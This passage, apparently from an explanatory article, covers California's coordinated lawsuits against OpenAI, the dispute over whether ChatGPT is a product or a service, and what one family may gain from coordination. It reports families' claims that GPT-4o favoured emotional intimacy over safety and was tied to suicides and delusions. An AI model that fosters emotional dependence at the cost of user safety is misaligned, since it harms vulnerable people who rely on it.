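California groups the lawsuits as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) No. 5431. Coordination lets one judge decide shared questions once, while each plaintiff keeps a separate case. Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated 12 suits on February 3, 2026, nine days before Wan's likely date of death, according to the Superior Court of California, County of San Francisco. OpenAI supported coordination. The Raines and First County Bank, a plaintiff in another suit, opposed it.

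Murphy recommended San Francisco as the site and paused the cases until a judge was assigned to manage them. During the pause, the parties could not file new motions over evidence or continue challenging the complaints, but they still had to discuss disputes over evidence they had already requested.

By December 1, the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the main disputes is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt it from strict product liability. The families say that it is a product, and that choices such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety are defects in it.

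If OpenAI won on that question, the Wans would lose their product claims but keep their negligence claim. They would then have to prove that the company was careless, and they could no longer use the exception in *Ault* to introduce improvements in later models as evidence.

Coordination could also give Wan's parents evidence they would struggle to obtain alone, such as internal records about GPT-4o's training, its behaviour in long conversations and the decision to keep offering it, which are relevant to many of the suits. But the early cases mostly concern suicide and delusions, and the original petition called the group "psychological harm" litigation. Those plaintiffs will have little reason to investigate what happens when someone stops lamotrigine, so Wan's parents will need their own medical experts and a close reading of her chat logs to prove what caused her death.
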